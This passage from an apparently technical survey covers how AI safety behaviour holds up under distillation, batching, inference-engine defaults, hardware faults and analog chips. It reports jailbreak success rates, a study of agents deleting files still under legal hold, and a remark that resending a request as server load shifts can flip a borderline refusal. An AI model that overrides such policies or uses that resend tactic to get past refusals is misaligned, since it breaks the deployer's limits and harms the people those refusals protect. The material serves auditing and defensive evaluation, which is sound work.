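Safety can survive distillation if the developer trains for it. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by pushing a model's activations along the refusal direction until the model refused everything, including harmless requests. Because a faithful copy of this teacher would have been useless, they trained the student on only 100 harmful requests and compared its probabilities with the teacher's on only 50 tokens that the teacher strongly favoured when refusing. Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its average score on general tasks stayed at about 69%. The gains for two Llama models were smaller.

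Distillation can also teach a specific decision. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small agents that decide whether to carry out actions such as deleting a file. After correctly deleting a file whose legal hold had been lifted, an agent became more likely to delete a similar file that was still on hold. The worst affected model avoided this mistake in only 47.1% of episodes. They then trained twelve models on the decisions of a teacher that rarely made this mistake, using examples that contained both kinds of file. All twelve then avoided it at least 99.9% of the time. The result is good evidence about this mistake but weak evidence about others, because the training examples closely resembled the test.

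A harder test is whether the student's safety lasts after fine-tuning. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, using a teacher whose developers had included safety material in its training from the start. They compared students of the same size before and after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems.

| How the student became safe | Successful attacks before fine-tuning | After |
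|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Teacher's text (off-policy) | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student's own text, scored by the teacher (on-policy) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The two distilled students looked equally safe before fine-tuning, but afterwards one was three times as vulnerable as the other. The teacher's vulnerability rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so even the better student acquired only part of the teacher's robustness. When Shang and colleagues replaced 20% or more of the mathematics problems with harmful examples, the on-policy student lost its advantage over ordinary safety training.

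Lee and colleagues used distillation to remove a skill more durably. Standard removal methods mostly hide the skill, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. When they trained a network with random weights to copy the treated model, it learned the wanted skills but little of the hidden one, so it relearned that skill much more slowly than the treated model did.

### What to test again

Tests of a teacher mainly help identify possible faults in its student. If the teacher cheats or complies with a certain kind of jailbreak, the developer should look for the same fault in the student, even if the training data appear harmless. Good results for the teacher are much weaker evidence about the student, because the student can lose refusals it had before distillation or keep unsafe habits from its own starting model.

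The only way to show that a student refuses harmful requests as often as its teacher is to run the student on such requests and count its refusals. The developer should therefore repeat every behavioural safety test on the student, including jailbreaks and harmless requests that it might wrongly refuse. Proofs about the teacher's function don't apply to the student's. A detector that reads the teacher's activations must be rebuilt for the student and tested on known cases. If customers will be able to fine-tune the student, the developer should also fine-tune it on a typical harmless task and run the safety tests again.

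If the student does badly in testing, comparing it with its starting model shows whether distillation made it less safe or whether the weakness was already there. Comparing it with a control student trained on an unmodified teacher's answers, as König and colleagues did, separates the effects of the teacher's fault from those of training in general. The second comparison requires a version of the teacher without the fault, which the developer may not have.

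Neither comparison would reveal a behaviour like the French answers if nobody tried the trigger. A developer can at least record which model the teacher and the student each started from. Hidden traits are worth searching for whatever the starting models were, but a shared starting model is a reason to search harder.

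## Moving a model to other chips and serving software

A developer can move a model to a new server without changing its weights. The abstract model is then the same one the evaluators tested, so any difference in behaviour must come from the arithmetic, the settings, or a fault in the software or the chip.

### Why a busy server can give a different answer

The batch size affects the order of addition because a GPU is fastest when all its cores are working. When the server processes many requests together, each core can have its own sum. When it processes only one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a long sum between several cores and then add the partial results. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, describes this change of strategy for matrix multiplication.

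Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, so that numbers between 10 and 100 are 0.1 apart. It has to add four terms for each of two logits:

| Logit | Exact sum | Idle server: two cores add two terms each | Busy server: one core adds all four in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry": 12.4 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 12.52 | 12.4 + 0.08 → **12.5** | **12.4** |
| "Sure": 12.4 + 0.06 − 0.04 − 0.04 | 12.38 | 12.5 − 0.08 → **12.4** | **12.5** |

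On the busy server, each 0.04 is too small to change 12.4, so none of the three affects the total. The idle server first adds two of them to get 0.08, which is large enough to change the total. With greedy decoding, the idle server begins its answer with "Sorry" and the busy one with "Sure".

Real machines keep more digits, so this happens only in a near-tie. But one different word usually changes the words after it, because a text that begins with "Sure" is likely to continue quite differently from one that begins with "Sorry".

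The abstract model's only input is text, but the server's output also depends on how many other requests it is processing. Nothing in the abstract model corresponds to that number. In a passage that Willison quotes, Thinking Machines points out that servers with CPUs or TPUs have this problem too, not just those with GPUs. Thinking Machines got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

A small shift in a token's logit changes its probability most when that probability is near 50%. If the probability is p and the logit shifts by a small amount Δ, the probability changes by about p(1 − p)Δ. A shift of 0.1 therefore changes a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern when they ran the same questions alongside randomly chosen others. Probabilities between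 10% and 90% varied substantially, while those near 0% or 100% varied much less. The variation was similar in all four models they tested, and on both Huawei and Nvidia chips.

Fu and colleagues suggest that one run may therefore be enough to estimate how much a model's answers will vary. An auditor could use this to find fragile refusals by looking for requests where the refusal's first token had a probability well below 1.

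### Refusals at different batch sizes

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes a refusal. Three models with one to three billion weights answered the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32, using greedy decoding. Some prompts tested safety, and others tested knowledge and reasoning to show how often batching changes answers of any kind.

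After a manual check, Kadadekar estimated that the verdict changed in about 0.16% of the safety comparisons, or one in 600. An automatic scorer had reported 0.51%, compared with 0.14% for the other comparisons, which made refusals look unusually fragile. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. The rest were scoring errors, for example where a model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate relies on one person's judgement.

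Kadadekar also compared 15 models and found that safety verdicts changed about as often as other verdicts. Between zero and 2.39% of safety verdicts changed, depending on the model. There were 159 changes from complying to refusing and 81 from refusing to complying. These figures come from automatic scoring without the manual correction, so the real rates are probably lower.

The best predictor of changed refusals was how often batching changed a model's output at all (a correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models). The type of safety training had no detectable effect, though 15 models are too few to rule one out. An auditor can therefore screen a model by counting changed outputs, without judging whether any of them are harmful.

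A separate experiment kept the batch size at eight and varied the content of the other requests. It found no overall effect, but it could not have detected a shift smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 verdicts that changed, 28 became less safe. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had really run together in only 22.1% of cases, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

A rate of one in 600 is small compared with the effects of quantization, and Kadadekar recommends checking quantization first. The rate matters more if someone is trying to get around a refusal, because they can resend the same request as traffic rises and falls and get several different answers, even from a server that uses greedy decoding. This would work only for requests the model was already close to complying with.

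### Making the answer independent of the batch

Batch-invariant code adds the numbers in the same order at every batch size. In the three-digit example, it might always split each sum between two cores, so the answer would begin with "Sorry" no matter how busy the server was. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization, the operations in a language model that sum long lists of numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another widely used engine, that builds on this work.

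With these batch-invariant kernels, all of Thinking Machines' runs gave the same output. Kadadekar tested vLLM's version on 55 prompts whose verdicts had seemed to change with the batch. The verdict changed on 22 of them with standard vLLM and on none with the batch-invariant version, which also kept the wording of every answer the same. The test covered only three small models on one type of GPU.

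A repeatable answer isn't necessarily a more accurate one. If the code in the example always gave each sum to a single core, every answer would begin with "Sure", although the exact logits favour "Sorry". But repeatability lets an auditor apply results from an idle test machine to a busy server, as long as both use the same batch-invariant code on the same type of chip.

This code is slower because it can't switch to the fastest strategy for each batch size. Morph, which sells AI code-editing tools, puts the overhead at about 34%. *IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which SGLang's deterministic mode processed up to 52% less text per second on Llama-3 models. The two figures use different measures. If Morph's overhead is extra time, it means about 25% less text per second, while a 52% loss means the same work takes about twice as long. Recomputing only the near-ties,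 as MarginGate does, should add less overhead.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes the feature as a beta version. On Huawei's Ascend chips, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* instructions for that hardware, operators also have to switch off prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier work on prompts that begin the same way. Even then, the guarantee can fail when memory runs out. The server drops a request and later recomputes its text by a different route, whose arithmetic doesn't match the original.

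Other conditions on the machine can also change the answer. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If the experts don't all fit in the GPU's memory, some engines run the rest on the computer's main processor. By default, llama.cpp divides the experts between the two processors according to how much GPU memory is free when it starts.

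Gu and colleagues ran a model with 30 billion weights this way on 16 mathematics problems. When they restarted llama.cpp while an idle program occupied 4 GiB of GPU memory, only three of the 16 answers stayed the same over their first 2,048 tokens. Restarting it without the idle program reproduced all 16 original answers.

The network ranks its experts and sends each token through the top eight. The two processors round differently, so when the eighth and ninth experts are nearly tied, rounding can swap them and send the token through different weights. The resulting change in the logits may be much larger than the rounding error, which makes a small ε hard to guarantee for such models.

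IsoMoE removes this dependence by making the GPU reproduce the main processor's arithmetic bit for bit. It also ran 1.26 times as fast on average as the fastest existing system, because it stores the weights more compactly without loss and keeps both processors busy. Exact agreement therefore doesn't always require a slower system, although IsoMoE guarantees that agreement only for the same hardware, software and batch of requests.

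### The same weights in different engines

Changing the inference engine can change the model's behaviour much more than changing the batch. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on four tests of mathematics, science, factual knowledge and programming. They prepared the prompts outside the engines so that differences between the engines' templates wouldn't affect the results. Every engine used the same weights in FP16, the same type of GPU and greedy decoding, and processed one request at a time.

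The largest difference was in the mathematics scores of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a model trained to reason at length. The reference scored 78.47%, and Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, scored 61.87%, or 16.6 percentage points lower. That drop is equivalent to about 219 of the 1,319 problems, but Ollama's final answer differed from the reference's on more than 360, so many of the changed answers did not lower the score.

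Most of the gap came from default settings. Ollama added a beginning-of-text marker to prompts that Pape and colleagues had already prepared, even with the option meant to send them unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. Such a penalty typically divides a token's logit by 1.1 if the token has already appeared and the logit is positive. A repeated token with a logit of 20 would drop to about 18.2, below a new token with a logit of 19. This is harmful in mathematics, where a correct solution has to repeat the same numbers and symbols.

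Pape and colleagues removed these defaults one at a time:

| Engine | Original score | Without the added marker | Without the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | | |
| vLLM | 78.32% | | |
| SGLang | 78.24% | | |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | | |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |

The three engines without these problems were within a quarter of a percentage point of the reference. LMDeploy was too, once the added marker was gone. Ollama's two improvements add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap.

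The remaining differences come from arithmetic, and Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimization that consistently helped or harmed the models. On the science test, turning off prefix caching raised the same model's score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp. LMDeploy broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily, depending on which part of the chip finished first. Making it choose the lowest-numbered token, as the reference does, lowered the score by 3.54 points. The test has only 198 questions, so 3.54 points is a net change of seven answers.

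If the deployed build uses a different repetition penalty, it chooses tokens by a different procedure, so it isn't running the program the evaluators tested, even if its arithmetic is perfect. An operator can correct this by copying the reference build's settings. Numerical differences are harder to remove because they depend on how each engine carries out its calculations, so the auditor has to measure their effect.

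The choice of engine also affected safety. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful compliance varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, and 51.8% of the attacks succeeded in vLLM. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the attacks in every engine, with a success rate of 2% in vLLM. Pape and colleagues traced the causes of the differences only on the mathematics and science tests, so it isn't clear how much of the 8.9 points came from default settings and how much from rounding.

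Changing the GPU affected scores less than changing the engine. Pape and colleagues repeated the mathematics test for two models on a different type of Nvidia GPU. Within each engine, scores changed by at most one percentage point, but scores still differed by up to 17.2 points between engines. Differences between engines also persisted when the models sampled tokens at temperature 0.7.

An auditor may be unable to find out which engine produced a published result. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and examined 9,018 research papers that ran language models with downloadable weights. Of the 2,257 papers that provided no code, only 36% named the engine.

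### Three faults at Anthropic

Copying the settings doesn't help if the serving software has a fault. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account, describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the systems that run its Claude models.

| Fault | Effect | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% at the peak |
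| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | Tokens that should almost never appear got a high probability, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | The most probable token could disappear from the choice | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing error shows how much the risk can depend on where people use a model. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their later messages then tended to go there too. The error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

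The compiler bug involved the last step of generating text, in which Claude's software samples from the most probable tokens. It includes just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, usually 99% or 99.9%. To find these tokens quickly, the TPU servers used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

Two problems combined:

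1. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler carried out some of the operations in FP32, which the TPU handles natively. Different operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out.
2. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for tokens that disappeared at temperature 0. In August 2025 they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and removed the workaround while rewriting the sampling code. It had also been hiding a deeper bug. With certain batch sizes and configurations, the approximate method returned completely wrong results.

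Mixed precision can lose the top token. As a simplified example, suppose that token has a probability of 0.6004 in FP32. BF16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0039 apart, so 0.6004 rounds to about 0.6016. If one operation records the highest probability in BF16, and another keeps only tokens whose FP32 probability is at least that high, the top token is dropped because its probability is about 0.0012 too low.

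This kind of fault is dangerous because a wide margin doesn't protect against it. Suppose a model is almost certain to refuse, with "Sorry" at 98%, "Sure" at 1.5% and "Well" at 0.5%. Ordinary rounding would hardly change these figures. But if the software drops "Sorry", it rescales the other two to add up to 100%, and "Sure" rises to 75%. The 2ε rule doesn't apply because the error occurs after the logits are computed, and the logits themselves may be accurate.

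Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect the drop in quality users were reporting. McAllister gives several reasons. Many tests score only the final result, and Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a strange word in the middle of an answer may not affect the score. The compiler bug was also inconsistent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

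Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public page for the incident, didn't list Opus 3 as affected until September 12, more than two weeks after the faulty code went into use. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution.

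Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more of the operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on the systems that serve users. An evaluation on a separate test server could not have found the routing error, because its requests didn't pass through the faulty router.

InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent absence of unit tests and thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations of the whole model. A unit test gives one component an input with a known answer. For the sampling code, the test could supply a list of probabilities and check that the code keeps the highest one. This would detect the error directly, even if the finished answer looked fine. The test would have to cover the batch sizes and configurations that triggered the bug,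 and run the same compiled code as production. Both types of test are useful, since a unit test of the sampling code wouldn't have found the routing error.

Software outside the model can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced another decline to three changes in its products. Anthropic had changed how much Claude Code reasons by default, added a caching optimization that discarded earlier reasoning, and edited the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation) to make answers shorter. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the interface through which other developers call the model directly, so an auditor who tested only that interface would have missed the decline.

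### Chips that give wrong results without warning

A processor can also run correct code and get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Manufacturing defects or wear can cause it, and it may appear only with certain instructions, data or temperatures, so a faulty chip can pass its factory tests.

The damage depends on which bit is wrong. Suppose the logit for "Sorry" is 14 and the chip stores it in BF16:

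| Bit that flips | Stored value |
|---|---|
| The last digit | 14.0625 |
| The sign | −14 |
| The highest bit of the exponent | About 4 × 10^−38, or practically zero |

The top error matters only if "Sorry" is nearly tied with another option. Either of the others would leave "Sorry" almost no chance of being chosen. Most errors would occur earlier in the network, and later layers may dilute or spread them.

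Large operators have measured how common faulty processors are. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) tested more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that about 3.6 in 10,000 produced silent errors. At that rate, a group of 10,000 processors has a 97% chance of containing at least one that is faulty.

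Both studies concern general-purpose processors, and the rate for AI chips may differ. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. A wrong number that didn't stop or visibly disturb the training wouldn't be counted.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip may not expose the fault. Hochschild and colleagues describe a core that made matching errors when encrypting and decrypting data, so it recovered its own data intact, but decrypting that data on any other core produced nonsense. A better check is to run the same prompts on several machines and compare the results.

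Batch-invariant code makes this comparison much more informative, because identical machines should then agree in every bit, and a single difference is a reason to investigate. Without it, batching changes some answers, so an occasional wrong result from a faulty chip looks like harmless variation.

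## Running a model on analog hardware

Two healthy digital chips running the same batch-invariant code produce results that match in every bit, but two healthy analog chips don't, because each holds a slightly different copy of the weights. Engineers are still interested in analog chips because they could save a lot of energy. Digital chips spend much of their time and energy moving weights out of memory, whereas an analog chip multiplies inside the memory. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100 GPU for models that fit on the chip.

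### Multiplying with currents

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying a list of activations (a vector) by a grid of weights (a matrix). An analog chip stores each weight as a memory device's conductance, which is how easily current flows through the device. The chip applies each activation as a voltage to one row of the grid. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage, so each device does one multiplication. The currents in a column flow into a shared wire, where they add up to one entry of the product. Conductances can't be negative, so chips often represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

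Suppose two activations arrive as 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and each of two columns computes a logit. Conductances are in microsiemens and currents in microamperes.

| | "Sorry" conductances | "Sure" conductances | "Sorry" current | "Sure" current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 30 and 20 | 28 and 22 | 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = **8.00** | 0.2 × 28 + 0.1 × 22 = **7.80** |
| Chip A | 29.1 and 19.4 | 28.84 and 22.66 | 7.76 | **8.03** |
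| Chip B | 30.9 and 19.4 | 27.16 and 22.66 | **8.12** | 7.70 |

Every conductance on both chips is wrong by 3%, but chip A begins its answer with "Sure" and chip B with "Sorry". If each of the four devices can be 3% too high or 3% too low, there are 16 possible chips, and four of them begin with "Sure".

Real chips have several sources of error:

| Step | Error | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an activation into a voltage | The converter has a limited number of levels and cuts off values outside a fixed range | Fixed by the design |
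| Storing a weight | *Programming error*: the device ends up near the intended conductance but not exactly at it | When someone reprograms the chip |
| Keeping the weight | *Drift*: the conductance changes with age | Gradually |
| Using the weight | *Read noise*: the conductance fluctuates | At every use |
| Turning a current into a number | The converter rounds the current and cuts off large values | Fixed by the design |

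Better circuits would reduce these errors, but Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) note in *Analog Foundation Models* that the power and chip area required grow exponentially with precision. Some drift is easy to correct. If every conductance in the example fell by 10%, the currents would be 7.20 and 7.02, and multiplying both by the same factor would restore them. No single factor can correct drift that differs from device to device.

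### A different copy on every chip

On analog hardware, each chip has its own errors in the weights, and they change as the chip ages. Rounding weights to 4 bits also introduces errors, but they are the same on every machine that loads the rounded file, so a refusal test on one machine is good evidence about the others, apart from differences in settings and arithmetic.

A bit-exact check is impossible in principle. A conductance is a continuous quantity, and any measurement of it is noisy. The chip's converters output digits, but a working chip may output different ones when it repeats a calculation, so a mismatch isn't evidence of a fault. An auditor can only check that results agree within some tolerance ε, as in Horsman and colleagues' account of physical computing.

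The mapping from devices to weights can differ between chips. On the flash-memory chips that Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Autoregression*, software moves weights from defective columns to spare ones and records where they went. An auditor would need that record for each chip.

The verified property therefore has to hold for a probability distribution of weights. If W is the intended set of weights and E is the random error that a chip adds, the claim has the form

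P(the model with weights W + E has the property) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of chips that may fail. In the two-by-two example, the property "the answer begins with 'Sorry'" holds only if δ is at least 0.25.

An auditor could estimate δ by testing a random sample of chips. If all n chips in the sample pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 0.05^(1/n) of all such chips would pass. That lower bound is only 74% for a sample of ten, and raising it to 95% takes a sample of 59. The result also applies only to chips of about the same age as the ones tested. The auditor could instead test every chip and retest each one as it ages.

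### Making models tolerate the errors

Büchel and colleagues, mostly at IBM, adapted two models to analog chips: Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B. Their method was a form of distillation:

1. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text.
2. A copy of the model trained to match the original's probabilities on that text.
3. During training, software kept adding fresh random noise to the copy's weights. The noise was typically 2% (Phi-3) or 3% (Llama) of the largest weight in the same channel, meaning the weights that feed one output.
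4. After each update, the software clipped unusually large weights.

Clipping helps because one very large weight would otherwise confine the others to a small part of the chip's conductance range, where noise is large relative to the weights. In a comparison on Phi-3, clipping raised accuracy under noise by 2.5 percentage points, and adding noise during training raised it by another 0.5 points.

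They then simulated programming errors, using measurements from a 64-core IBM chip. They repeated each test with ten random sets of errors, each representing one programmed chip. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Original, no errors | Original, simulated errors | Adapted, simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
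| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |

The adapted models did better even though their simulation included 8-bit converters, which the simulation of the original models left out. But they still lost about four points, and the losses grew with time after programming. On medical exam questions, the adapted Phi-3 scored 45.9% one minute after programming and 33.7% after a simulated year. Guessing would score about 22%.

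The adapted model is trained to imitate the original, so developers have to repeat the original's safety tests on it. *ABNAT* (2026) reports that training with noise can restore a model's answers while changing its attention, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. This is a further problem for evidence from activations. Also training the noisy model to match the clean model's attention reduced these changes by 86%.

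Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining. Their method rotates the weights before storing them and reverses the rotation digitally after the multiplication, which leaves the result unchanged in exact arithmetic. For example, a rotation can turn the weights (8, 0) into (5.66, 5.66). This makes the largest weight smaller, so the same conductance error affects the result less. The method also subtracts each input's average value and adds its contribution back digitally.

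In a simulation of resistive memory one day after programming, the accuracy of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% without the method, but only to 72.2% with it. The abstract model stays the same, so safety evidence from the original is still relevant, but the chip's remaining errors could affect refusals.

Another option is to leave the stored weights unchanged and train a small LoRA adapter. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a reasoning test under analog noise from 38.0% to 70.7%, still about 15 points below the digital model.

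### How far analog chips are from large models

Nearly all these results come from simulations. Büchel and colleagues report that researchers had validated noise-tolerant training on recent analog chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights. Feng and colleagues have since run two models, each with about eight billion weights, partly on a cluster of 16 chips. The chips handled the multiplications by stored weights, and digital processors did everything else. Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. Feng and colleagues warn against treating their set-up as evidence that the complete model ran on the chips.

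The effective error on these chips was about 15% of each weight. Llama-3-8B could tolerate only about 3% without losing more than 2% of its score, according to a provisional estimate.

The other model, LLaDA-8B, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which starts with blank positions and fills in the most probable words first, wherever they fall in the text. It can leave a doubtful word until more of the text is in place, while Llama must produce words in order and build on any mistake. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation in a small diffusion model by making it fill in a word either at the start or eight rounds later. Waiting cut the mismatches in the rest of the text from 83.5% to 26.5%.

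Size is another obstacle. An array of 512 by 512 devices holds about 262,000 weights, so a model with eight billion weights would need around 30,000 arrays, while the IBM chip has 64 cores. Attention is also hard to move onto analog arrays because it multiplies numbers that change with every request. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) simulated storing the key-value cache on analog arrays. Average perplexity was 33.91 under noise, and protecting selected parts of the cache reduced it to 11.95.

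None of these studies ran a complete language model with billions of weights on analog chips. The largest model they simulated, Phi-4, is small compared with the models most people use.

### Random noise and refusals

Most of this research measures accuracy, but Büchel and colleagues also tested refusals. They used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, some harmful and others that only sound harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?". GPT-4 judged the answers. The ± figures are standard deviations across the ten simulated chips.

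| Model | Weight errors | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | None | 82.0% | 18.4% |
| | Simulated | 73.3% ± 6.7 | 11.4% ± 4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, adapted | None | 81.5% | 16.0% |
| | Simulated | 80.7% ± 2.5 | 16.5% ± 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | None | 77.0% | 8.0% |
| | Simulated | 79.1% ± 8.7 | 11.4% ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, adapted | None | 88.5% | 16.4% |
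| | Simulated | 87.5% ± 2.4 | 16.7% ± 4.3 |

Noise made the original Phi-3 refuse fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless. The original Llama's average refusal rate hardly changed, but the rate varied so much between simulated chips that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The adapted models varied much less. However, the adapted Llama refused twice as many harmless prompts as the original even without noise, so the adaptation itself had changed its behaviour. The drift simulations covered only two multiple-choice tests, so they don't show how a year of ageing would affect refusals.

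Other researchers have added random noise to ordinary digital models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% |
| Weight noise, weakest setting | 10.4 | 14.7% |
| Weight noise, strongest setting | 20.8 | 16.7% |
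| Activation noise, 8% of normal variation | 12.3 | 20.3% |
| Activation noise, 10% of normal variation | 15.9 | 25.7% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% |

Rounding hardly affected the model's text prediction but nearly doubled its compliance with harmful requests. The strongest weight noise damaged text prediction far more than rounding did but weakened refusals less. This fits Kaya's finding that random errors shifted refusals less, on average, than real rounding errors of the same size. Analog errors may therefore be less harmful on average than their size suggests, though the errors on a particular chip could still be worse than average.

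The exact rates depend on which classifier judges the answers. Under even stronger activation noise, one classifier labeled 23.3% of the answers harmful and another labeled 62.7%. The noise also wasn't based on measurements of a chip, so the table can't be used to predict the refusal rate of any real analog device. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that small shifts in a model's internal states can trigger unsafe answers. They attribute this to safety training that teaches a model to refuse without changing its internal representations enough.

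Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals more robust. They define a model's sensitivity to noise as

average loss with random noise in the weights − loss without noise

where the loss measures how badly the model does on safety training data. After ordinary safety training, they added a short stage that computes the loss at randomly disturbed weights and adjusts the model to lower it. At the strongest setting, weight noise had raised the original model's harmful compliance by 6.0 percentage points. The increase was 5.3 points after the ordinary safety training and 3.7 after the extra stage. This helps, but a low average loss doesn't rule out a few chips that fail badly.

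### Weights that suit only one device

In all this work, the intended weights still exist as a digital file that people can load onto another chip. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving up this portability. As *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) explains, Hinton calls the knowledge in ordinary weights immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine. If a device learns weights that depend on its own quirks, they are useful only on that device, and the computation is mortal because "it dies with the hardware".

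Suppose one device always produces a conductance 3% below its setting. Training would raise the setting to 30.93 to get a conductance of 30. On a second device, which produces 3% more than its setting, the same setting would give 31.86, so the settings learned on the first device would be wrong for the second.

People run models on analog hardware to save energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the hardware does this by using its physics directly, which also lets manufacturing variations affect the computation. Standard training also needs an accurate backward pass through the network, which is difficult on such hardware. Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm uses only forward passes. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) describes training a small physical array this way to classify bears, with results similar to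 those of standard training.

A partly mortal language model is easier to imagine. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep the pretrained weights fixed on the analog arrays and train a LoRA adapter to suit both the task and the hardware's errors. If each device trained its own adapter, the devices would start with the same model and end up with different ones.

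An auditor of a fully mortal model would have no abstract model to compare other devices with. The auditor could measure the device's conductances and write down an approximate function, but a proof about that function would apply to the device only if it allowed for measurement errors and later drift. Testing a digital student distilled from the device would give direct evidence only about the student. Testing the device itself would give the most direct evidence, and the device would then be both the reference build and the deployed build. The auditor would have to repeat the tests as the device aged and after any further learning.

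The auditor could also verify the training procedure by training many devices and testing a random sample. As with ordinary analog chips, even if 59 sampled devices all passed, one device in twenty could still fail, and the auditor would have to test every device to find the failures. If a device that had passed broke, its replacement would need its own tests, even if it had been trained identically.

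## Checking which model a machine is running

Many auditors have no direct access to the machine. They send requests to a provider's API, the interface through which other programs use a model, and get text back. The model's name is only the provider's claim. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides such a claim into claims about the model family, its version, its number format, the serving settings and the behaviour of the interface.

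Some checks test whether the provider loaded the same file as the evaluators, some test whether the machine computes the same function as the verified model, and others test whether it behaves the same way on a sample of requests.

### Repeating the calculation bit for bit

An auditor who has the weights can run the provider's calculation again and compare the results. Rounding differences would seem to rule out an exact match, but Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a provider can nearly always record what causes them:

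- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format the server uses;
- how the provider divides the model among chips;
- the version of every piece of software;
- the batch size at each step.

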